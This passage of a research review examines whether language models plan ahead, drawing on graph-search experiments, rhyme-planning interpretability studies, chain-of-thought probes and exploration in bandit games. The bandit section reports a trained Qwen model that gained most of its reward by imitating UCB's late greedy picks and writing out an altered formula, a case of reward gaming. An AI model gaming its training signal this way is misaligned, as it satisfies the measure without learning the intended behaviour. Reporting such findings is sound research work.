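Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) go further in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, reporting that standard autoregressive transformers can learn the original task perfectly. They trained the models to predict the graph's description as well as the path, much as ordinary pretraining covers every token of a text. When only the path counted toward the loss, learning was slow or stalled. They suggest that predicting the description forces a model to represent the graph's structure, but they leave the exact reason open. The number of examples needed rose steeply with the size of the graph, and they stopped training after 50 million examples.

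Bachmann and Nagarajan had already allowed that special workarounds might exist, and Frydenlund accepts that the original setup fails. They disagree about which setup ordinary text resembles. People write about goals a sentence away and goals a chapter away, which looks more like Frydenlund's mixed training than like training on thousands of arms of equal length. That is a reason to expect less trouble from pretraining on text, but it is an argument by analogy that neither side has tested on text.

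### Training on more than the next token

One remedy edits the training text and leaves the model and the objective almost unchanged. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) copied a later piece of the text into an earlier position, between two special markers. In the example, the training text would be 7, then 1 between the markers, then 5, 1, 8. The model can find 1 by taking a single step back from the goal, and once 1 is in the context, 5 is easy to find.

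They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, on a mix of edited and unedited examples. After ordinary training, the model scored 50%, 20% and 5% on graphs with two, five and twenty five-node arms. Training with the notes raised all three scores to 100%, even when the model wrote no note before answering. On graphs with two ten-node arms, it still guessed unless it first wrote down part of the plan in a note, which raised its accuracy from 50% to 91%.

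The benefit carried over to a more realistic algorithm, which finds groups of nodes in a graph that can all reach one another. On the largest problems, accuracy rose from 27% to 48% without notes and to 51% with them. For stories, GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the new model's output to that of an ordinary model prompted with examples 77% of the time when the researchers specified a later sentence as the goal, but only 40% of the time when they specified no goal. The stories were very simple, but the results don't support the idea that ordinary training keeps a model from planning a plot.

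Multi-token prediction changes the objective instead. The network gets several output heads, each predicting a token a different distance ahead. At the center of the example graph, one head has to predict 5 and another has to predict 1 without seeing 5, so it can't copy the edge from 5. After training, the model uses only the next-token head and writes one token at a time.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, found that multi-token prediction with one extra head reached 100% accuracy on graphs with two arms of five nodes, using 500,000 training graphs. Next-token training stayed at 50% regardless of the amount of data. They also built a tree that branches at every step, so copying an edge never determines the next node. Next-token training made progress there, as one would expect if the shortcut was part of the problem. Multi-token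 prediction still did better in most settings, especially with little data or a small model, so it does more than block the shortcut.

A proof for a simplified two-layer transformer suggests another effect of adding a head that predicts the node two steps ahead. The graph has two arms of three nodes: the center, a middle node and an end. The node two steps ahead is the goal, which already appears in the prompt, so the extra head trains the first layer to attend to the goal. The second layer then only has to find the node that points to it. With next-token training alone, both layers have to learn their roles at the same time from a single error signal. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern of working backward from the goal in an eight-layer transformer on a graph with five arms of five nodes.

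Outside graph tasks, the gain from extra heads depends heavily on the task. On small satisfiability puzzles, the type of problem Lin and colleagues used in their hardness proof, accuracy was 10.4% with next-token training, 28.2% with one extra head and 87.5% with six. In Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

Other experiments are less favorable to multi-token prediction. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), a four-head version failed on graphs with five arms of length five. The only method with perfect accuracy there trained the model to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear. Frydenlund likewise got better results from ranking future nodes than from predicting them as an unordered set. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that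 several multi-token objectives made models noticeably worse at predicting the next token. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, still uses a version of multi-token prediction, as Huang and colleagues note, and earlier work found that the method improved results on mathematics and programming tests. Those improvements may not come from better planning, though, because a model can get better at such problems for many other reasons.

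### Writing in a different order

If the path is easy to find from the goal, a model could also start writing from that end. In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict any part of a sequence from any other part by hiding a random share of the tokens, from almost none to almost all, and having the model fill them in. On a star with two arms, this method reached 100% accuracy, compared with 50% for next-token training and 49% for next-token training that also included the reversed sequences.

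Kitouni and colleagues' tests on text measured memory rather than planning. Small models trained on Wikipedia passages answered questions that ran in the same direction as the text (forward) or against it (backward). Models trained with the new method answered 7.9% of the backward questions correctly, compared with 4.3% for next-token training, but only 11% of the forward questions, compared with 14%. Kitouni and colleagues say the main drawback is that the new objective is harder to learn, since guessing a distant word from little context is much harder than guessing the next one.

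Filling in tokens hidden at random rates is mathematically a form of discrete diffusion. A discrete diffusion model starts with an entirely blank answer and fills in the blanks over several rounds, in any order. Trainin and colleagues compared one with an autoregressive model built on the same twelve-layer transformer. Both could reach perfect accuracy on the star graph, but the diffusion model needed far fewer training examples, and the gap widened as the graphs grew.

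The diffusion model's advantage came from the order in which it filled the blanks. Across several graph shapes, it started next to the goal and worked back to the center without being told to. The two models needed about the same number of examples when Trainin and colleagues had both write the path backward. The same was true when both had to predict only the first node after the center, because there were no other blanks to fill in first. So the diffusion model was no better at the search itself. Trainin and colleagues conclude that it had found an efficient way to avoid looking ahead rather than learning to do it.

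Trainin and colleagues also report that full-size diffusion models did better than autoregressive ones on established planning tests, and that writing out intermediate steps helped the autoregressive models. How far the diffusion models' advantage extends depends on whether a problem has an easy end to start from. When the researchers added a junction at the goal as well, the diffusion model started in the middle of the path and worked outward. But when a factory schedules jobs to finish as early as possible, nobody knows in advance what the last hour of the best schedule looks like, so there is no fixed endpoint to trace back from. Trainin and colleagues say it is unclear whether diffusion helps when both directions are equally ambiguous.

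### From small models to large ones

Most of these models were small and trained on a single puzzle. A large pretrained model has been trained on vast amounts of text, including worked solutions to search problems, and might already have the operations it needs. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested this by making models name the first node immediately, with no written reasoning. Each model was trained on arms of one length, with only the correct first node as the target, so there was no shortcut to learn and no easier version to build on.

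A model counted as succeeding at a given length if it did reliably better than guessing for at least one number of arms, which is a generous standard. The table gives the greatest length, in nodes after the center, at which each model succeeded.

| Model | Preparation | Greatest arm length |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
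| Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | No examples | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

The small transformer could solve stars with arms as long as those in the example above, but failed when the arms were one node longer. This agrees with the results of Bachmann and Nagarajan, whose stars had arms of at least four nodes after the center. Larger models handled many arms much better than long ones. Qwen2.5-7B perfectly solved stars with ten arms of three nodes, which the small transformer could not do. OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, and fine-tuning might raise its ceiling above seven.

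Models could carry out longer searches than they could learn from direct training. Those that learned on shorter arms did better than chance on arms of up to eight nodes, even though training directly on arms of six, seven or eight nodes never got a model above chance. Xu and colleagues also cite Saparov and colleagues, whose small transformers managed at least fifteen steps in a single pass after training on a mixture of short and long searches. Together with Frydenlund's results, this suggests that the main obstacle is the lack of easier examples. When Xu and colleagues instead taught models to write out the backward search, the models solved arms of twenty nodes after only 20 training updates.

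Model size alone does not predict success. Thankaraj and colleagues found that ordinary next-token training taught Llama 3.2 3B to solve stars with two and five arms of five nodes perfectly, while the 1B version did no better than guessing. Those arms are one node longer than the larger Qwen2.5-7B could handle in the experiments of Xu and colleagues. The two groups used different base models and different training targets (a whole path versus a single node), so the cause of the difference is unclear. The 3B model also did no better than guessing on stars with twenty arms and on stars with arms of ten nodes.

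Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence against a general failure in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. They had a model memorize one very large star graph instead of reading a new one in each prompt. The training data contained every edge, in both directions, and the correct first node for 75% of the arms. They then gave the model the end node of one of the remaining arms and asked for that arm's first node.

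With next-token training, the model got as many as 100% of these right, on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. It did this without later nodes as intermediate steps, a condition under which GPT-2 large had done no better than guessing. When the team put a new graph in the prompt, as in the original task, next-token training failed again.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues propose that the model had arranged its memory like a map. The network represents each node as a list of numbers, and nodes on the same arm ended up with similar lists. The model could therefore find the first node by picking the center's neighbor whose list best matched the goal's, without tracing the arm step by step. This arrangement appeared even when the model had learned only single edges and had never seen a path.

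If large language models store what they know in a similar way, the same model could choose a sensible first step on a familiar subway network but guess on a fictional one described in the prompt. Noroozizadeh and colleagues caution that the evidence so far is from symbolic puzzles and that results for reasoning in natural language are mixed. Scheduling a factory's orders is more like planning a route on the fictional subway, because the jobs and deadlines are new each time and a model asked for an immediate answer has to work out their consequences from the prompt.

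## Do trained models look ahead internally?

Next-token training scores a model only on its prediction of each next token, but it also rewards computation that pays off later. As a transformer reads or writes text, it keeps the hidden states it computed at each position, and every later position can draw on them. If a prediction twenty tokens further on is wrong, training adjusts the computation at that position and also the earlier computation that fed into it. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the whole training signal as a double sum:

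Σ ∂Lⱼ/∂θᵢ, summed over every position i and every position j ≥ i

Here Lⱼ is the error at position j, and θᵢ is the model's weights as it uses them at position i. The terms with j = i improve the immediate prediction, while those with j > i reward preparation for later predictions.

This incentive is limited because the earlier tokens in teacher forcing come from the training text, so training gives the model no signal about whether a different earlier token would have led to a better ending. It rewards the model for preparing information for later predictions, but not for steering the text toward a good result. But people often choose a word with a later one in mind. Someone who writes "an" before "accountant" has already chosen the noun, so a model has to anticipate the noun to predict "an" reliably.

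### Preparation or coincidence

Wu and colleagues' breadcrumbs hypothesis is that the features that best predict the next token also happen to help predict later ones. The alternative, which they call pre-caching, is that the model computes features for later tokens that are of no use for the next one. To tell the two apart, they trained some models without the j > i terms, the gradients from the loss at a later position j to the hidden states at position i. Later positions could still read the earlier hidden states, but training no longer shaped those states to suit them. The resulting rise in error measures how much the model gains from pre-caching.

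The first experiment used an artificial task that calls for preparation. The model reads a list of random numbers and, at each position, a random switch determines whether it must output the current number or the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers x. A small network can compute one sine per position and store it, but it struggles to compute ten at once. When the switch selected the sum 30% of the time, ordinary training reached an error of 0.003 and the restricted training 1.03, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. The ordinary model still computed sines in advance when the switch selected the sum only 1% of the time, although each stored sine then had about a 90% chance of never being needed.

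On ordinary text, restricted training raised the error of a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 only slightly, from 3.28 to 3.40. A model that could not use earlier positions at all scored 5.33, so the restricted model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what such small models do, but they found that pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. Their training sequences were only 64 tokens long, which left little room for long-range preparation, and even their largest model is tiny by current standards.

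### A rhyme chosen before the line

Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of planning because the second line has to end in a word that rhymes with the first, and the words before it have to lead up to it. In a 2025 study published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found that the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku often plans the rhyme before writing the second line, rather than writing a plausible line and looking for a rhyme only at the end.

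Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Researchers examined the model with a transcoder, an add-on network that breaks a model's internal activity into features that each tend to respond to one recognizable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

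To test whether the model used these features, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break. The model then tended to end the line with "habit" instead, and it also changed the earlier words, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit", which no longer contains "like". In the original line, the "rabbit" features had activated other features that are usually active before phrases such as "like a", so the planned ending had helped select "like" several words earlier.

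In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green" taken from a different poem. They tried this at one position at a time, and it changed the final word only at the line break. They then added the "rabbit" or "green" feature in 25 randomly sampled poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The 70% figure may be slightly too high, since one of the successes they display ends in "hare" rather than "rabbit".

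The model may not always plan this way. Jacopin (2026) notes in *Planning or Improvisation?* that the Anthropic team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. In the rest, either the transcoder missed these features or the model improvised.

### Looking for the same thing in open models

Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on Claude, so three teams looked for rhyme planning in models with public weights. They reached different conclusions, partly because they set different standards for what counts as planning.

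*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for saying that a model plans. The model's internal representation of a future word must cause it to write that word (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that fit that word (backward planning). Being able to read a future word from the hidden states is not enough, because a word can be predictable without a plan, as when a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6.

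Researchers tested five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on phrases such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because the noun will be "accountant". The largest model produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Switching off the internal features for the coming noun made successful models less likely to write "an", and amplifying those features fivefold helped models that had failed. Models below 14 billion parameters could often work out that one dog was left in a story, but they did not use that number when choosing the verb just before it and wrote "there are 1 dog".

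Couplets require planning over a longer distance, and Hanna and Ameisen found mostly forward planning in them. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. Amplifying the features for a different sound at the end of the first line made it switch to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, but the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. The rhyme seems to have little influence on most of the line, and the model retrieves the sound from the first line only near the end. In a few cases it prepared a short phrase, such as "in the night", before reaching the rhyming word.

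Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, report more planning, in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's hidden states over 85 lines ending in one sound, subtracted the average for another sound, and added the difference to the hidden state at a single token while the model wrote. Doing this at the last word of a couplet's first line changed the rhyme in every model. For example, after a first line ending in "brick", Google's Gemma 2 9B ended the second line with "every trick". When the hidden state was shifted toward words like "pain", it was more likely to write "sun and rain".

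Maar and colleagues tested whether the earlier words of the second line led up to the rhyme. They deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model fill in that word. Every model still supplied a word with the original rhyme sound more often than chance. For lines written under the intervention, the models supplied the new sound about as often. The effects were generally stronger in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions.

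However, an intervention at the last word of the first line may only change which sound that line seems to end on. This would influence the second line even if the model had not chosen a word in advance. The line break is a better place to test for a plan because it has no sound of its own. Interventions there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Even in Gemma 2 9B, two components that attend to the end of the first line accounted for 59% to 93% of the intervention's effect in four examples, and they mattered mainly toward the end of the second line. This pattern resembles the late retrieval that Hanna and Ameisen describe.

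Jacopin tested whether four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters plan a rhyme at the line break. Adding a rhyme word's feature there made the word appear immediately. In one setup with Gemma 2 2B, it became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end stayed the same. Since the chosen features might have missed a plan, Jacopin also replaced the model's entire hidden state at the line break, in every layer, with the state from a poem that differed only in its last rhyming word. The new rhyme then appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment could have detected a true rate of about 1.4%. The two hidden states differed, so the line break carried some information about the preceding word, but the model did not use it to choose the rhyme.

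These results are compatible. A small model can retrieve the sound from the end of the first line when it needs a rhyme, while some larger models also store it at the line break, where it influences more of the second line. Jacopin likewise treats the negative result as a limit on where the Anthropic finding applies, not a refutation. Model size can't fully explain the difference, because Qwen3 14B showed little backward planning and the smaller Gemma 2 9B showed more, although the two teams measured it differently.

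### Reading the end of a chain of thought from its beginning

Writing a couplet requires a model to anticipate one word, perhaps six or eight words ahead, but a chain of thought can run to thousands of words, and its conclusion may depend on every step. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu and colleagues tested whether hidden states early in the chain already contain the conclusion.

Add-on networks called probes took the hidden state at one position in the chain of reasoning and predicted one of the next eight tokens, the chain's total length, or the final answer. If the model had already worked out a precise plan, a probe should be able to find traces of it.

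Of the 12 tasks, three were step-by-step procedures, such as counting digits or following arrows around a loop, five involved mathematics or logic puzzles, and four relied mainly on knowledge or reading comprehension. The researchers used Qwen3-32B as released and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning. The smaller model's reasoning was shorter and more decisive, so they treated its foresight as an upper bound for these tasks.

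In the parity task, the model must decide whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. It writes a running count as it goes through the list. Right after the last digit was counted, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.97 for the smaller model and 0.94 for the larger one. One digit earlier, the probability was 0.51 for both, when guessing would give 0.50. By then the models had written down nearly the whole count, and the last digit was in the prompt, but the probe still could not read the result from their hidden states.

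The other predictions also suggested a short horizon. For the next two tokens, the smaller model's probe had the correct token among its top five guesses more than half the time. Accuracy generally fell after that, and the probe predicted further ahead only in tasks such as parity, where the written reasoning follows a regular pattern. Early hidden states predicted the length of the reasoning well only in parity and one other task, where that length depends on the length of the list in the prompt. In the task of following arrows around a loop, the length depends on the route, and the probe could not predict it reliably.

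On knowledge questions, by contrast, the first few tokens of reasoning often contained a hint of the final answer. Xu and colleagues call this a vague impression rather than a plan because, on almost all tasks, it was less accurate than the answer the model gave without reasoning. The hint was still useful. When they let Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning whenever the probe was confident, the model skipped it on 16.2% of the questions in a common-sense test and on none of the parity questions. Average accuracy across all tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

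### Measuring shared information without a probe

A probe can mislead if it is powerful enough to work out the answer itself or too weak to find information that is there. *Internal Planning in Language Models* therefore uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The researchers trained one network to compress all of a prompt's hidden states into one of 256 codes, and another to compress the hidden state behind each output token into one of 64. They trained both only to reconstruct the hidden states, not to forecast anything, and then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together.

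The researchers applied this method to small models trained for the study. When a model continued sequences from an artificial grammar, the information that the prompt's hidden states shared with the output fell to about a fifth of its initial level by the tenth token. It did not decline steadily when a model had to find a path through a graph. On short paths, with two nodes between start and goal, the prompt's hidden states shared more information with the second node than with the first, which would fit a search that starts from the goal.

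Each graph had two correct paths, so the researchers could also look for traces of the one the model did not take. In a model with ordinary next-token training, the hidden states shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with a dead end. With longer paths, the ratio fell to 1.45. The model found a correct path in 60% of these longer graphs. Two of the three main routes in them lead to the goal, so choosing a route at random could do about as well.

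The researchers also tried ordinary probes on the artificial grammar. Probes that predicted tokens clearly beat chance only for the next token, and probes that predicted later hidden states had about the same error at every distance. The probes therefore did not clearly show the horizon, even though mutual information declined steeply.

One reason probes can mislead is that their scores partly reflect how hard the target is to predict. Suppose X is a random number between 0 and 10, one target is always zero, and another equals X half the time and zero otherwise. A probe that sees X predicts the first target perfectly, although X contains no information about it, but makes errors on the second, about which X contains a lot of information.

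This objection weakens comparisons between different tasks or different kinds of target in Xu and colleagues' experiments. It weakens the parity result much less, since the target there stays the same and becomes readable within one step. Mutual information also has limits, because compressing more than half a million numbers into one code discards almost everything, and the shared information need not influence what the model writes. Only interventions like those on the rhymes can show that the information has such an influence.

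### Does a short horizon lead to bad choices?

In the three step-by-step tasks, early hidden states revealed almost nothing about the final answer, but knowing the answer would not change the correct steps. In the parity task, the next step is to count the next digit whether the final count turns out even or odd. In the loop task, each point has only one outgoing arrow, and in the list task, a fixed method finds the largest sum. Similarly, a person starting a long division doesn't know the last digit of the result, but isn't being short-sighted.

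Choosing between errands is different because the best first step depends on what happens later. Even then, a learned rule or a written note can replace internal foresight. A probe placed early in the reasoning tests the model before it has written anything down.

To connect a short horizon to greedy choices, researchers would need a task where the immediate and eventual rewards conflict, and would have to probe the model just before it picks an action. They could then check whether the model chooses badly when its hidden states contain little about later rewards, and whether adding that information changes the choice. None of the 12 tasks has this conflict, and neither do the rhyme experiments, since the model gives up nothing by preparing for "rabbit". The rhyme experiments show that a model can look ahead, but not that it would accept a worse step now for a better result later.

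### Why a capable planner might start badly

A model might also be able to plan and still take a poor first step. Yan and colleagues attribute this, as explained earlier, to uncertainty about the prompt. They express the idea with Bayes' rule:

P(s | I) ∝ P(I | s) × P(s)

Here s is a complete response and I is the prompt. P(s) represents the model's general habits for this kind of task, and P(I | s) measures how well the prompt fits that response. When the prompt's style is unfamiliar, P(I | s) is about the same for many responses, so the choice among them depends on P(s).

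Suppose that, before accounting for the prompt, a model gives a probability of 0.7 to plans that start with groceries and 0.3 to plans that start with the parcel. If the prompt fits the parcel plans ten times as well, the model starts with the parcel 81% of the time. If unfamiliar wording reduces that factor to two, it starts with the parcel 46% of the time. The prompt's influence grows as the model writes, but by then the model may already have put groceries first.

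This account could also explain the short horizons measured with probes. If the implicit plan changes as the text grows, early hidden states will predict later tokens poorly even if the model had a complete plan at every moment.

The first of two experiments tested this with guesses of adult heights. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct each wrote 69 lists of 60 supposedly random heights, using greedy decoding. Regressions then predicted later heights from the models' hidden states. As in earlier studies, the predictions were much less accurate for heights further ahead. But at a fixed distance of eight tokens, or about three heights, they improved as the list grew. Toward the end of the list, the hidden states accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in later heights for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen.

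Yan and colleagues interpret this as a plan becoming stable, but repetition could produce the same pattern. Greedy decoding often falls into loops, and a list that keeps repeating the same few heights is as predictable as 0, 2, 4, 6. Each regression also used several thousand variables to fit only 69 lists. Their method penalizes complicated fits, which reduces the risk of overfitting but doesn't remove it.

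The second experiment used the lists of random numbers described earlier, for which the correct average is known. The models' first numbers tended to be too low, and later ones moved toward the true average, sometimes overshooting it. When the example numbers came from a bell curve, Llama's first number was significantly off for six of the seven averages tested, and Qwen's for four. When the examples came from the model itself, the counts fell to four for Llama and two for Qwen. These counts fit the theory better than the direct comparison between the two conditions did, which gave mixed results.

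If the theory is right, a model should choose better first actions after restating a task in its own words. Yan and colleagues did not test this. They call the restriction to lists of numbers a major limitation, since free text may not follow the same pattern.

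## How is greedy bias measured in repeated choices?

Most tests of greed, unlike the rhyme experiments, use a game where looking for a better option can mean giving up points. In a multi-armed bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, the player chooses repeatedly among several options, called arms. Each arm has its own average payoff, unknown to the player. In every round the player picks one arm and sees only the payoff from that arm. Trying an unfamiliar arm may earn fewer points, but it is the only way to find out whether that arm is better.

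Three measures describe how someone plays:

- Regret is the total expected loss from not always picking the best option. If the best option pays μ* on average and the player's pick in round t pays μₜ on average, regret is the sum of μ* − μₜ over all rounds.
- Action coverage is the share of options that the player has tried at least once.
- The fraction of greedy picks is the share of rounds in which the player picks the option with the highest average payoff so far.

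### How one lucky reward decides a game

Suppose there are five buttons, and each press gives either 1 point or nothing. In the main test by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, button E gives a point 60% of the time, and A, B, C and D each give one 40% of the time. A purely greedy player presses each button once and then always presses the one with the best average. If only A gives a point in the first five rounds, A's average is 1 and E's is 0. A's average soon falls toward 0.4, but it can't reach 0 because A has already given a point. The player therefore never presses E again, and E's average stays at 0.

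Over 100 rounds, the player presses a worse button 99 times and loses an average of 0.2 points each time, for a regret of 19.8. The player immediately abandons E, the best button, in about 35% of games, because E gives no reward on its first press 40% of the time and at least one of the other four buttons gives one 87% of the time.

Coverage is 100% in this example, so it would not reveal the problem. It would reveal a different problem. If the player presses A first, wins a point and never tries anything else, coverage is 20%.

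A standard algorithm called upper confidence bound (UCB) avoids both problems by giving each option a score:

score = Q + C × √(log t / N)

Q is the option's average reward so far, N is how often the player has tried it, t is the number of rounds so far, and C sets how much the algorithm explores. Untried options have an infinite score, so the algorithm tries them first. If A has given a reward once in four presses after eight rounds and C is 0.5, A scores 0.61 and E scores 0.72, so the algorithm returns to the less-tried buttons. Because log t keeps growing, UCB never permanently stops trying an option.

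### Early results with GPT-4

In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave this game to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Their one successful setup gave GPT-4 a hint to explore, a summary of each button's results so far, and chain of thought. Over 40 games of 200 rounds, GPT-4 went the whole second half without pressing the best button in 3% of games with the summary, and in 12% of games with a plain list of past rounds instead.

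The table compares three GPT-4 setups with two algorithms in games of 100 rounds. The reward is a median, scaled so that always pressing the best button would earn 1 on average and never pressing it would earn 0.

| Player | Greedy picks | Games without the best button in the second half | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 76% | 2% | 0.55 |
| Purely greedy algorithm | 100% | 48% | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 52% | 50% | 0.63 |
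| GPT-4, asked for probabilities | 45% | 0% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4, hint, summary and chain of thought | 69% | 0% | 0.47 |

In 100-round games with the basic prompt, GPT-4 earned more than UCB even though it stopped choosing the best button in half of them. In other games it happened to settle on the best button early, which earns a lot in a game that short. Over 500 rounds, it stopped choosing the best button in more than 60% of games and earned much less than UCB. Short games can therefore make poor exploration look good. GPT-4 played only ten games per setup, so small differences in the table could be due to chance.

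The fraction of greedy picks can also be misleading. GPT-4 with the basic prompt made fewer greedy picks than the UCB algorithm but explored far worse. When the prompt asked for a probability for each button instead of a choice, GPT-4 explored too much and kept pressing all five buttons about equally often.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also warn against judging greed from single decisions. A greedy pick is often correct once a player has explored enough. The researchers showed GPT-3.5 the first 30 rounds of a game and asked only for the next pick. UCB made the greedy pick 84% of the time when the earlier picks were random, but only 55% of the time when another good algorithm had made them. Two of the four GPT-3.5 setups looked reasonable by this standard, although both failed in full games.

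### The buttons that Gemma 2 never tried

Schmied and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each model played 64 bandits, each with ten colored buttons, for 50 rounds per bandit. With chain of thought, the 2B model tried 40% of the buttons on average, and the 9B and 27B models tried 65%. Without it, all three tried about 25%. The models stopped trying new buttons after about ten rounds, even though they had enough rounds left to try the rest. With twenty buttons, the larger models tried only 45%.

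These results depend partly on the wording of the task. When the options had numbers instead of colors, the 27B model tried almost 90% of the options when there were ten and 60% when there were twenty.

The models chose poorly mainly because they lacked information. A program that made them try every button once at the start reduced regret more than any other remedy the researchers tested, and with it the 27B model nearly matched UCB. That model could pick a good button once it had results for all of them, but it did not try them all on its own.

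A model can also repeat a choice for reasons unrelated to its payoff. One is what Schmied and colleagues call frequency bias, the tendency to pick whatever appears most often in the prompt. To separate it from greed, they generated a few rounds of random play and then repeated the last choice up to 100 times. They counted a pick as copying only if another button had a higher average payoff. The 2B model copied the repeated button 96% of the time. The 27B model did so 14% of the time, but most of its picks were greedy. The researchers suspect copying comes from pretraining, in which models learn to imitate text.

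Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, found that GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to follow the latest payoff rather than the better average. The models chose between two options 100 times and saw both payoffs after every round, so they hardly needed to explore. Across four tasks, the rule "pick whichever option just paid more" matched 78% to 91% of their choices, depending on the model and how it received the history. The greedy rule, "pick the option with the better average", matched only 51% to 67%. Following the latest payoff can look greedy, but it ignores the earlier payoffs that a greedy player would include in the average.

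### Knowing what to do and doing it

Schmied and colleagues also tested whether Gemma 2 27B explored badly because it couldn't work out how to explore. They prompted the model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate every button's score and act on the result. They counted the reasoning as correct if the button with the highest calculated score was the right one, which happened 87% of the time.

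Even when its reasoning was correct, the model usually pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. The share of these greedy actions is 64% in the paper's introduction but 58% in its results section, compared with 21% for the button that UCB would pick. The researchers call this mismatch between reasoning and action the knowing-doing gap.

The gap shows that models are strongly reluctant to try new options, but not that they generally ignore their own reasoning. UCB gives untried buttons an infinite score, so its choice can differ from the best tried button only while some buttons remain untried. In each of these greedy actions, then, the UCB choice was an untried button and the model pressed one it had already tried. A model that avoids the same button for 40 rounds also adds 40 errors to the count.

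Newer models can act on the probabilities they estimate, at least in simple problems. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the probabilities models reported with the decisions they made. On the simplest problems, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got both right every time with reasoning turned on. As the problems got harder, these models lost points mainly because their probabilities were wrong, not because they failed to act on them. But the problems did not involve repeated choices, so the models had no reason to explore.

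### Training models to explore

Reinforcement learning improved exploration in Gemma 2, but not by much. Schmied and colleagues trained the 2B and 9B models on chains of thought the models had generated, rewarding those that led to higher payoffs. Regret fell for both models. The share of ten buttons that the 2B model tried dropped at first, but ended 12 percentage points above where it started. Copying of repeated actions fell from 70% to 35% when the prompt contained at most ten repetitions, but stayed common when the prompt contained many.

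Giving the model an extra point during training each time it tried a new button in a game raised coverage to 70%, compared with 50% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Training the 2B model to imitate UCB's choices brought its regret close to UCB's.

In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that training can also make a model greedier. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on games with five options and tested it over 300 rounds.

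| Player | Best option picked | Greedy picks | Games without the best option after round 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.1% | 65.4% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on payoffs | 79.8% | 91.7% | 1.6% |
| Reinforcement learning to match UCB | 85.7% | 97.0% | 7.8% |
| Fine-tuning on worked UCB examples | 81.3% | 95.5% | 6.2% |
| UCB | 80.6% | 95.4% | 3.1% |
| Purely greedy algorithm | 71.7% | 98.3% | 25.0% |

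All three kinds of training made the model pick the best option more often, but they also made it more likely to abandon that option completely. Each row covers only 64 games, so 7.8% is five games and UCB's 3.1% is two.

The model that learned to match UCB wrote out a slightly different formula in 98% of its reasoning. It replaced log t, which grows every round, with log(N + 1), which grows only when the player picks that option. In the earlier example, suppose the player has pressed A 100 times and A's average is 0.4. Under the model's formula, A scores 0.51 and E, after one unlucky press, still scores 0.42. Under real UCB, E's score would have risen to 1.08, and the player would try it again.

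Chen and colleagues attribute this to the reward for matching UCB. Late in a game, UCB almost always chooses the greedy option, so a model can earn most of the reward by doing the same, without learning when to explore.

The models in the two studies started with opposite problems, so the studies are less contradictory than they look. Gemma 2 2B left most buttons untried and had to learn to explore more, while Qwen 2.5 7B spread its picks too widely and had to learn to concentrate them. Qwen's prompt also included every option's average, the kind of summary that had helped GPT-4.

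### Does the bias persist in newer models?

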